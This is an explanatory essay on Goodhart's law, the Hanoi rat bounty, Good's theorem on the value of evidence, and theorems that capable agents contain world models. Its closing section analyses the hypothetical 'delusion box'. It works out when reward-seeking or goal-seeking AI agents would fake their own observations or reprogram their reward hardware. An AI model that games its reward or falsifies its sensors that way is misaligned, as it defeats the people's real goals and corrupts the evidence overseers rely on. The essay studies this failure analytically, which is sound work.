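# Why agents want not to be deceived, and how pursuing a proxy goes wrong

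## Agents, models, evidence and proxies

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Writers on education, medicine, management and artificial intelligence have since added examples. Most of them treat the law as a point about incentives, but it also bears on the more general problem of relying on evidence. Anyone who wants the world to be a certain way can only use evidence to find out whether it is. Evidence can fail to match the facts because someone has arranged it or has tried hard to make it look better.

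### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French administration of Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats. Bubonic plague was spreading out of southern China, researchers had recently traced its transmission to rat fleas, and brown rats had settled in the new sewers under the French quarter. The historian Michael Vann found the episode by chance in a colonial archive, in a file on the destruction of animals in the city. He described it in two interviews, *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) and *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Franceschini). The file held about a hundred forms with daily totals of rats killed, which start in April at a few hundred, soon run between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day pass 20,000.

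Officials did not want thousands of corpses delivered to city hall, so they asked for only the tails and paid a cent or a few cents for each (accounts differ). After about three months, they learned that live rats without tails were running around outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could still breed. Investigators also found rat farms in the suburban villages and a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam). *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Vann's daily totals do not show whether the population surged, because they count rats killed, not rats alive.

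The administration is the principal, the person or institution that sets a proxy for others to pursue. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true goal. Here the true goal, written V, was a city with fewer rats, and the proxy, written M, was the number of tails handed in. The tails measured progress only indirectly. Each tail was supposed to mean a dead rat, each dead rat one fewer rat in Hanoi, and fewer rats less risk of plague. But some rats survived having their tails cut off, so a tail didn't always mean a dead rat. Others were farmed or smuggled in, so even a dead rat might never have lived in the city's sewers.

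### Agents and their models

An agent is anything that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. The rat farmers and the administration were both agents. (John and colleagues use "agent" more narrowly, for whoever or whatever the proxy measures, and call the principal a "regulator".) To expect anything, an agent needs a model, which is its picture of how the world is and how its actions would change it.

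An agent's model of the world is always incomplete. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy, like all real agents, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed copy of it, and every hypothesis she can consider may be wrong in some respect.

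What keeps a model in touch with the world is evidence. An observation e is evidence for a state of the world w when e is more likely if w holds than if it does not. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

P(w | e) ∝ P(e | w) × P(w)

In words, the probability of a state after the observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the observation would be in that state. The result depends heavily on P(e | w), which contains the agent's assumptions about how its observations depend on the facts. The Hanoi officials assumed that a tail on the counter was likely if someone had killed a local rat and unlikely otherwise. That may have been reasonable when the tail bounty began, but three months later it was badly wrong, although the tails themselves had not changed.

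### A thermostat and a candle

A heating controller is set to 20 degrees and runs the heating whenever a temperature sensor on the wall reads below that. Someone puts a lit candle under the sensor. The reading rises, the heating turns off, and the room cools to 12 degrees.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. A goal about the world, such as the room being at 20 degrees, is met only if the room is that warm. But if the goal was about observations, such as the sensor reading 20, the candle meets it and uses less fuel than heating the room. As long as nobody interferes with the sensor, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so an onlooker couldn't tell which one the controller had by watching it.

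They separate once an agent is able to light the candle itself. Take a more capable controller, in a room at 15 degrees, with two available actions. Running the heating brings both the room and the reading to 20 with probability 0.95. Lighting the candle brings the reading to 20 with probability 0.99 and leaves the room cold. Count success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with a goal about the world scores an action a by the average of V over the states that the action might produce:

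Σ P(w | a) × V(w)

This gives 0.95 for the heating and 0 for the candle. An agent with a goal about observations averages over the readings o that the action might produce:

Σ P(o | a) × M(o)

This gives 0.95 for the heating and 0.99 for the candle, so it lights the candle. It has made no mistake. Both agents can have the same sensor and accurate model, including the knowledge that candles warm sensors but not rooms. They differ only in which part of the model they score.

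An ordinary thermostat has no model that separates the room's temperature from the reading, so strictly speaking it has neither a goal about the room nor a goal about the reading. The loser in the candle case is the householder, who can tell the two apart and wanted the room warm.

### What counts as being deceived

In these cases, an agent is deceived when another party, or the agent itself, has arranged the agent's evidence so that it no longer follows the world. Evidence follows the world if it would have been different had the world been different. For example, a thermometer reading follows a room's temperature if it would have been lower had the room been colder.

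On this definition, deception does not require a lie. Every tail in Hanoi was real, and city hall had promised to pay for tails. The agent does not have to end up with a false belief either. If the candle burns under the sensor while the room happens to be at 20 degrees, the reading is correct, but it would be the same in a freezing room, so a householder who relies on it is right only by luck. Turning up the heating also changes the reading, but that is not deception, because it works by warming the room.

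Ordinary error falls outside the definition too. A cheap sensor may be off by a degree in either direction, and an agent can allow for that by taking several readings. Arranged evidence is harder to correct because whoever arranges it can choose where it is wrong, and will usually choose the point on which the agent's decision depends. An agent that knows about the candle has still lost a source of information, but it can avoid drawing a false conclusion.

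Agents also arrange evidence for themselves, and institutions may be as prone to this as people. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of how the law came about, Goodhart says that authorities who have set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour to do this, or not intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

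### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The regularity Goodhart had in mind was the demand for money, meaning the amount people and firms choose to hold given their incomes, the price level and interest rates. He had helped to estimate it, with equations he and Crockett presented in *The importance of money*, a Bank of England research paper of 1970. A follow-up study at the Bank in 1972 concluded that such equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy. If the relationship was stable, a central bank could use the stock of money to influence spending and inflation.

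In September 1971 the authorities changed the system in which the relationship had held. Until then they had limited bank lending directly. Under the reform, known as Competition and Credit Control, they dropped these limits and the large banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. The authorities now planned to work through the market, by adjusting interest rates and trading government debt. Goodhart's *Competition and credit control* (2015) describes this approach as a decisive break with the past.

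Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, took equations fitted to data from 1963 to 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. The equation for M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and eight of those errors were statistically significant. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, was more accurate, with significant errors in only two quarters. Hacche attributed the M3 errors mainly to a change in the banks' behaviour. Once free to compete, they bid for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit in their own names, which made interest-bearing money more attractive than at any time in the original data. When Hacche added the interest rate on those certificates to the equations, the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

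Goodhart took the problem to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of his conference paper, describes the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy" to operate. In the paper he proposed, as Goodhart's law, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He had noticed that the central bank in each country had picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in those aggregates.

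The British episode is less like the rat bounty than its reputation suggests. The banks were competing for deposits, and on Hacche's account the equations could fail without the banks gaming anything, because the old data came from before the rules changed. Some of the pattern across countries could have arisen even if nobody's behaviour had changed. If someone picks the steadiest of several records, it was probably steady partly by luck, so it will tend to be less steady later.

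The American psychologist Donald Campbell had been formulating a similar law for social statistics since about 1969, and gave it its usual form in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, written in 1976. Under Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was the school achievement test, which can be a valuable indicator under normal teaching. When scores become the aim of teaching, they become less informative and the teaching gets worse. Goodhart's sentence covers only the loss of information, while Campbell's law also covers damage to the thing being measured. Both happened to some degree in Hanoi, because the bounty paid people to breed rats.

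The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin (McIntyre 2000). Her version is more general than Goodhart's and also stronger, because Goodhart wrote of a tendency, whereas "ceases" suggests that the measure becomes useless. The evidence favours Goodhart's weaker claim. John and colleagues review examples from fields as far apart as economics and ecology, and find that the failure is often partial and depends on whether anything in the system counteracts it.

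### Four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" covers several different processes, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in a 2018 paper and Demski and Garrabrant summarise. In regressional failure, picking the highest scores also picks the largest measurement errors, so a basketball team chosen on height alone will play less well than its height would suggest. In extremal failure, optimisation reaches a range where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. AI developers encounter both regressional and extremal failure when they train a system hard against a learned score. In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Carrying an umbrella will not make it rain, and some heart drugs improved a measurement but increased deaths. In adversarial failure, the people being measured manipulate the measure, as the rat farmers did and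 as some English hospitals and ambulance services did a century later.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation pressure increases. Optimisation pressure is how hard someone selects actions or outputs for a high score. Regressional failure appears first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial failure. A proxy that does well in a cautious trial may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation, and there may be no sign of this during the trial.

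### Evidence as a proxy

Evidence is a proxy for the world. An agent that cares about the warmth of a room can observe only a sensor reading, just as an administration that cares about the number of rats can observe only a count of tails. In both cases, the observed quantity tracks the one the agent cares about only under certain conditions. When the rat farmers manipulated the tail count, they were manipulating the administration's evidence about its own city, so the failure of the proxy and the deception of the officials were the same event.

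Proxy failure does not always involve deception. Regressional failure requires only a choice among many noisy scores, and John and colleagues stress that proxies can fail without anyone intending it. But an agent with a goal about the world is vulnerable in the same way with or without deception, because its actions are only as good as the connection between what it observes and what it cares about. If that connection breaks, more of the same observations will not reveal it. The Hanoi totals looked most encouraging when the bounty was attracting the most rat tails. People discovered the scheme when they saw live rats without tails, which was evidence the bounty did not pay anyone to produce.

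## Why a car buyer wants the truth before choosing

A buyer is considering a used car that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. To the buyer, a sound car would be worth 3,000 more than its price, and a faulty one 4,000 less. Without more information, the expected gain from buying is 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 4,000 = −500. Walking away gives 0, so the buyer walks away.

This buyer doesn't value truth for its own sake, so any wish for accurate evidence must come from wanting a good car at a good price.

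### An honest mechanic and a bribed one

A mechanic offers to inspect the car for free. The mechanic's verdict is right 90% of the time, whether the car is sound or faulty, so half of all such cars pass. A car that passes is sound with probability 0.9, and buying it has an expected gain of 0.9 × 3,000 − 0.1 × 4,000 = 2,300. A car that fails is sound with probability 0.1, and buying it has an expected gain of −3,300. The buyer therefore buys only if the car passes. Since half the cars pass, the buyer's expected gain before the inspection is 0.5 × 2,300 = 1,150.

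The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses. Here it is 1,150, because the buyer expects to gain 1,150 with the inspection and 0 without it. The buyer should pay no more than that for the inspection. If the mechanic were never wrong, the inspection would be worth 1,500. If the mechanic were right only 57% of the time, the verdict would still carry some information, but a pass would no longer make the car worth buying, so the inspection would be worth nothing.

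Now suppose the seller has bribed the mechanic to pass every car. The buyer doesn't know this and still trusts a pass, so the buyer always buys, and the expected gain is −500. That is 500 worse than having no mechanic and 1,650 worse than having an honest one. The 1,650 comes entirely from the half of the cars that an honest mechanic would have failed, each of which loses the buyer 3,300 on average.

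A more suspicious buyer thinks there is a probability q that the seller has bribed the mechanic. Buying after a pass then has an expected gain, reckoned before the inspection, of

(1 − q) × 1,150 + q × (−500) = 1,150 − 1,650q

This is positive when q is below about 0.70. Above that, the buyer should walk away even if the car passes. If the mechanic charges 200, the inspection is worth having only if q is below about 0.58.

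For a buyer who knows q, a free inspection is never worth less than 0, because the buyer can ignore it. But suspicion still lowers its value. At q = 0.5 the inspection is worth 325 instead of 1,150, and when q is above 0.70 even an honest mechanic's pass is useless. The buyer can end up worse off than with no inspection only by being wrong about q. Someone who trusts the mechanic completely when q is actually 0.8 expects to gain 1,150 but loses 170 on average.

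### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. He was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A bettor may know only that the horse Eclipse will have the champion jockey, or may know that and much more. In either case, the bettor can correctly derive a probability that Eclipse will win from the evidence available. Ayer asked why the probability based on more evidence is a better guide to betting. Good answered that someone who bets on the fuller evidence can expect to do at least as well, and often better.

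Before Good, the statistician Leonard Savage had proved a version of the theorem in 1954, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had left another in two pages of unpublished notes. In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two arguments about repeated bets, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Torsell treats her as a forerunner of Good, whereas Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits her with the theorem itself.

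The theorem concerns an agent that must choose one of several acts. Act a has utility U(a, w) if the state of the world is w, and the agent gives that state probability P(w). The agent can choose now or first observe some free evidence e. Observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, according to the agent's present probabilities. Its expected utility is strictly higher if the agent might see something that would make another act better than its present choice.

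The proof takes four steps.

1. If the agent chooses now, it picks the act with the highest expected utility. Call this act a*.
2. Split the expected utility of every act according to what the agent might observe. Let g(a, e) be the sum over all states w of P(w and e) × U(a, w), which is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from cases where e occurs. Exactly one result will occur, so adding up g(a, e) over all the results gives the whole expected utility of a.
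3. If the agent looks first and sees e, it picks the act with the highest g(a, e). That act does at least as well as a* in the cases where e occurs, because a* is still available.
4. Add up over all the results. The total for looking first is at least the total for a*.

In symbols:

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

For the car and the honest mechanic, the parts are as follows.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
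|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1,150 | −1,650 | −500 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act in each column | 1,150 | 0 | 1,150 |

A buyer who looks before choosing can take the better entry in each column, instead of having to take a whole row. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total after-tax income. It can do no worse by choosing a separate tax regime for each state of the country than by choosing a single national one, since it could always choose the same regime everywhere.

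The guarantee holds only in expectation. Pettigrew gives an example in which sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so you would stay in. If you then learn that it is not raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10 and you go. But if it is windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had by staying in, even though what you learned was true.

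The expectation also depends on the agent's own assumptions about how likely each observation is in each state, which are the P(e | w) of Bayes' rule. The buyer who trusts the bribed mechanic can meet every condition of Good's theorem. The inspection is worth 1,150 by that buyer's probabilities, so the theorem holds, but the buyer loses money because those probabilities are wrong. A successful lie is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, and following the theorem doesn't protect an agent from one.

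### What the theorem assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out several conditions that the proof takes for granted, and later writers have added to them. Together they come to this:

- Looking is free, and knowing the answer does not change how good the outcomes are.
- Looking does not change the state of the world or the available acts.
- The probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses.
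- The agent has one definite probability for each state, and ranks acts by expected utility.
- The possible results do not overlap, and the agent can tell which one it has received.
- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act.

Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need the match, Abbott asks Costello whether he is sure it is dry. Costello says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

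### Exceptions that do not need a deceiver

The most common exception is information whose drawbacks outweigh its value. The buyer should refuse the inspection if the mechanic charges more than 1,150, or if it takes so long that the buyer misses a better car. Free information can have drawbacks too. In an example from the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first look at a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off without it. The agent can account for drawbacks like these by subtracting them from the value of the information.

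Other people may also react to what an agent knows. In a comment under the post *More accurate models can be worse*, a reader imagines a powerful being that wants the password to a vault. It will threaten you only if it correctly predicts that you know the password, so you would rather not know. The car buyer is safer. A seller who hears that the car has passed may raise the price, but the buyer can still walk away with 0. In the vault example, nobody is giving you false evidence. If anything, you have a reason to deceive the being by pretending not to know the password.

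A stranger exception arises when the agent's choice is correlated with the state of the world but does not cause it. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing 1,000. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of having chosen them would be, so it favours taking only the closed box.

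Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing, and assumes the predictor is just as accurate about players who get this offer. Players who look will take both boxes whatever they see, because doing so gets them an extra 1,000 either way. Agreeing to look is therefore a sign that the closed box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a player who follows this theory expects 900,000 from declining the offer and 101,000 from accepting it, and so turns down free information about what the closed box contains.

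Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds under it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this. In one of its cases, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks the player would pick without any evidence. Somebody who has seen the boxes offers the player a 90% reliable note saying which one holds the dollar. Without the note the player can expect the whole dollar, and with it only 90 cents. The standard proof values choosing without the note at 50 cents, because the player has no idea which box holds the dollar, but omits that whichever box the player picks is likely to be the right one. Cases like this depend on a good forecast of the agent's own choice, whereas a used car's condition does not depend on anyone predicting that the buyer will choose it.

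Two further exceptions arise if agents don't maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow use a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer a guaranteed 1 million over a gamble that pays 5 million on numbers 2 to 11, 1 million on 12 to 100, and nothing on 1. But when both options pay nothing on 12 to 100, most people prefer the gamble, which pays 5 million on 2 to 11, over the option that pays 1 million on 1 to 11.

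Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it is not, both pairs become the same choice between 1 million for certain and 5 million unless the number is 1. Taking the certain million would then go against their preference in the second pair, and taking the gamble would go against their preference in the first. So in at least one of the two decisions, they have a reason to refuse free, accurate information, because it either makes no difference or leads them to choose an option they now reject.

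Something similar happens to agents with imprecise beliefs, who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Pettigrew uses Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, in which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a prize for red to the same prize for black, but a prize for black or yellow to one for red or yellow. Each time, they choose the option whose odds they know. Learning whether the ball is yellow upsets one of these preferences, just as learning about the lottery number does.

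Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. They prefer theories that merely permit these agents to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. Ahmed and Salow leave open whether Allais's pattern is rational, and argue that "look before you leap" is no more obvious than the assumptions needed to rule the pattern out. None of these cases involves deception, since the evidence is accurate and nobody has arranged it.

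### Exceptions that a deceiver can use

Looking at evidence comes closer to being deceived when the possible results overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. If the number is even, the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Someone who doesn't look will not bet, but someone who looks will always buy the losing bet. This description is disputable because it assumes that viewers cannot tell exactly what evidence they have received. If they could, they would work out where the hand was.

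Pettigrew gives an example with the same structure, but with a speaker. A handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If it is rose or teal, its owner says "rose or teal". If it is ochre, the owner says "teal or ochre". The owner's answer is always true. The listener can take a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before hearing the answer, the listener expects to lose 1/3 and declines. After either answer, a listener who considers only its content gives teal a probability of 1/2, expects to gain 1/2, and accepts. So the answers always lead this listener to accept a gamble that loses 1/3 on average.

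A listener who knows how the owner chooses what to say can do better. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so that answer is a reason to decline. If the listener takes the gamble only after the other answer, the expected gain is 1/3. The listener avoids the mistake by updating on the fact that the owner gave a particular answer, as well as on its content. Likewise, a car buyer can safely learn that the mechanic passed the car, provided the buyer has a sensible view of how mechanics come to pass cars. The seller would like the buyer to go further and conclude that the car is sound.

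The last exception is the agent that doubts it will update well. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's proof requires the agent both to follow Bayes' rule and to be certain in advance that it will. People who know they are prone to fallacies, or who might one day have a stroke, should not be certain of this.

In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. If the first toss lands heads, she should think heads has a probability of 2/3 on the second. A modest bet on heads, which wins or loses 1, would then be worth 1/3. But she suspects that she would get carried away, become 90% confident, and take a bet that wins 2 or loses 10. By her present probabilities, that bet is worth −2. If the chance of getting carried away is ε, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε is above 1/7, so Ann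 should then decline to see the first toss, even if she would actually have reasoned well after seeing it.

Neth also proves more generally that if an agent has any chance of making a mistake in updating, and such mistakes are not correlated with which act is really best, then there is some decision for which the agent should refuse free information. This does not mean that agents should usually refuse it. In Ann's example, she should refuse only if the risk of a mistake exceeds one in seven, or one in six if the wild bet lost 9 instead of 10.

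Neth considers only true information, but the argument is also relevant to manipulation, because someone who tells you nothing false can still choose what to tell you so that you give it too much weight. In an older example from Skyrms, Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. If he trusted the sirens, his present probability of danger, given that he will later put it at 10%, would also be 10%. In fact it is much higher. Skyrms treats agreement between the two probabilities as the mark of a genuine learning experience. The buyer can apply the same test to the mechanic. Suppose q is 0.5 and the buyer expects to be 90% sure that the car is sound if it passes. By the buyer's present probabilities, a car that passes has only a 63% chance of being sound, so the inspection fails the test.

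Doubting oneself can reduce the expected gain from an inspection in the same way as doubting the source. Suppose the mechanic is honest, but the report comes with a visit to a persuasive salesman, and the buyer sees a probability ε of buying the car whatever the verdict. The expected gain is 1,150 − 1,650ε, which is the formula for bribery with ε in place of q. The two cases differ when the probability is above 0.70 and the formula is negative. A buyer who distrusts the mechanic can ignore the pass, so the inspection is worth 0 at worst, but a buyer who expects to give in to the salesman cannot plan on ignoring him and is better off staying away from the showroom. Ulysses likewise expected to give in to the song, so he prevented himself from acting on it.

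### From one car to almost any goal

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 applied similar reasoning to advanced AI systems. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Final goals can differ enormously, but nearly all of them require the agent to choose actions by their effects. An agent with a more accurate model of the world makes fewer mistakes in predicting those effects. So whatever its final goal is, an agent will usually have a reason to improve its model, even if nobody designed it to value truth.

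Good's theorem makes part of this argument precise. The proof works for any utilities, so it applies equally to someone who wants a getaway car and someone who wants to drive to work. But it gives an agent a reason to have accurate evidence and no reason to share it. The seller, for example, also wants to know whether the car is faulty, partly to decide whether a bribe is worth paying.

The strength of this reason also depends on the decision. Information is worth nothing to an agent if it couldn't change the agent's choice, so learning which song was playing when the last owner parked the car will not help the buyer. *More accurate models can be worse* makes this point about AI systems in which one part predicts the world and another part chooses actions. In its main example, a villain steals a hungry tourist's map and replaces it with a thick book listing the home of every resident. By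 most measures of predictive accuracy, the book is a better model of the city, but it shows no restaurants. This does not conflict with Good's theorem, because the theorem compares an agent's evidence with the same evidence plus something more, and the tourist lost the map.

A reader's comment under the post gives a more practical example from database software, which estimates how much work each way of running a query would take and picks the one that needs the least. When it picks badly, engineers usually give it more detailed statistics about the data, but occasionally it then picks something worse. This happens because the estimates are rough, and correcting one error can expose another that it had been cancelling out.

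The argument is weaker for some goals. An agent might want to remain ignorant of something, or have a goal so easy that any model of the world is good enough. An agent with a goal about its own observations needs to know how its sensors work, but it has no reason to keep them accurate.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, within a broad class of agents, any agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its environment behaves. Some AI researchers had hoped that an agent could be good at many things without an accurate model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to it directly.

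The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees which state it is in. Its policy is a rule that gives its next action for any goal and any history. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice among several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The failure rate d limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy. An agent with d = 0.5 achieves every goal up to the given depth at least half as often as the best policy.

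Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of P from the policy alone, and prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, when the agent is as good as possible. With a failure rate of d = 0.5, it is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. So we can estimate the probability to within 0.1 even from the policy of an agent that does only half as well as it could on long tasks. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth n grows.

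The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that turning the key starts an old car with probability P. The agent can aim for the car to start at most r times in the next hundred tries, or more than r times, and its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. When r is 0, "more than r" is usually the easier goal, and when r is 100, "at most r" is certain, so a competent agent switches goals somewhere in between. The best policy switches near the median number of starts, so if the switch comes at about 50, P must be about 0.5. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the failure rate appears in the bound.

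The theorem also shows how much worse an agent with a false model must do at some goal. Suppose an agent's policy gives an estimate of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.5. With n = 101, the bound allows an error that large only if d is at least 0.875. There must then be some goal within that depth at which the agent succeeds no more than an eighth as often as the best policy. Like the buyer who believes the bribed mechanic, the agent achieves less because of its error, whether that error came from bad luck or from somebody who arranged its evidence.

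The guarantee covers an agent that never does too badly at any of the goals, which is a demanding condition. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet it, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but they could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

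Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning it is optimal only at goals it must reach with its very next step, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, a driver with two keys who cares only about starting the car this time just needs to know which key is more likely to work. The driver would need to know how often the car starts to decide whether to rely on it for a hundred mornings.

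The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about rare events. If P is 0.001, then with n = 101 and no failures the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can be very good at goals of this depth and still not know whether a one-in-a-thousand event is possible. This matters for deception, which may be rare in an agent's experience. An agent that has met thousands of honest mechanics can have an excellent model of cars without knowing that a mechanic can be bribed.

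Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the original result to agents that choose partly at random and agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, as long as the failure rate is below one half. For P = 0.5 and a hundred tries, the new bound is about 0.07 with no failures and 0.09 with a failure rate of 0.25. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a hundred tries here correspond to a goal depth of 201. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering just two alternative sequences are enough to recover the probabilities from an agent that does not act at random.

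The extension to partial observation applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. As Cifuentes explains, the goals are still about the real states, so the agent must know the odds to choose the easier goal, though it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals were about observations instead, the result would not hold in general. If every state looked the same, an agent could meet all such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the real states.

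### Having an accurate model and wanting one

Richens and colleagues show that a capable agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but they are explicit that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan. The theorems therefore don't prove that capable agents want the truth. In principle, the policy could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. Someone could work out the transition probabilities from the table, much as one could learn about the moon from a book of tide tables, but the table would not look for better evidence or notice that a mechanic had been lying.

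An agent that wants an accurate model makes choices that would improve it, such as paying for an inspection and trying to find out whether the mechanic is honest. Good's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility will make such choices, and Omohundro and Bostrom argue that most final goals would lead an agent to make them. An agent may have a good model but no tendency to improve it, for instance because its training is over and none of its tasks reward it for checking. The car buyer, by contrast, knows almost nothing about this car and would pay up to 1,150 for an honest opinion.

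## Agents that can fake their own observations

The car buyer wants an honest mechanic because a false pass leads to buying a bad car. If the buyer's only goal were to hear that a car had passed, bribing the mechanic would be a good way to achieve it. An agent whose goal is about its own observations has the same reason to fake anything it perceives, as long as it has some control over what reaches its sensors.

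### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent control its own observations. Everything the agent observes of the world first passes through this "delusion box". At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, and a program for the box to run. The initial program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that alters its observations in any way it likes. The box stands for any similar shortcut that a capable agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

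Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents, which differ mainly in what they count as utility. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far and picks the action with the highest expected future utility.

The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation at each step, and wants these rewards to be high. The box can set them all to 1. Whether the agent tries this depends on the probability p it assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it.

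If the agent tries the box, it expects at least p, because it gets 1 whenever the box exists. If it doesn't, it expects at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r)

This generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Trying the box is certainly better when p is greater than 1 − p(1 − r), which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent with an ordinary reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that usually gets 0.9 has less to gain and may wait until it is about 91% sure. Either agent may switch earlier. For example, if the first agent expects 0.5 from honest work whether or not the box exists, it will switch once it is more than 50% sure. Exploring the world can make an agent as sure as it needs to be, so doing well at the real task only delays the switch.

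The goal-seeking agent wants to reach a goal once, and each extra step halves the value of reaching it. Suppose it is a robot that has to bring a parcel to a doormat, and the goal counts as reached when its camera shows a parcel there. Fetching the parcel takes five steps, so success is worth 1/32. If the box can produce the same picture in two steps, success through the box is worth 1/4. The robot will therefore use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is more than one in eight.

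This result depends on how Ring and Orseau define the goal. Despite the agent's name, its utility is a function of its observations only. If the goal were for the parcel to be on the doormat, a picture of a parcel would not achieve it, and the argument would fail.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps making errors in a complicated world, so it programs the box to show something simple, such as a blank screen, and predicts that.

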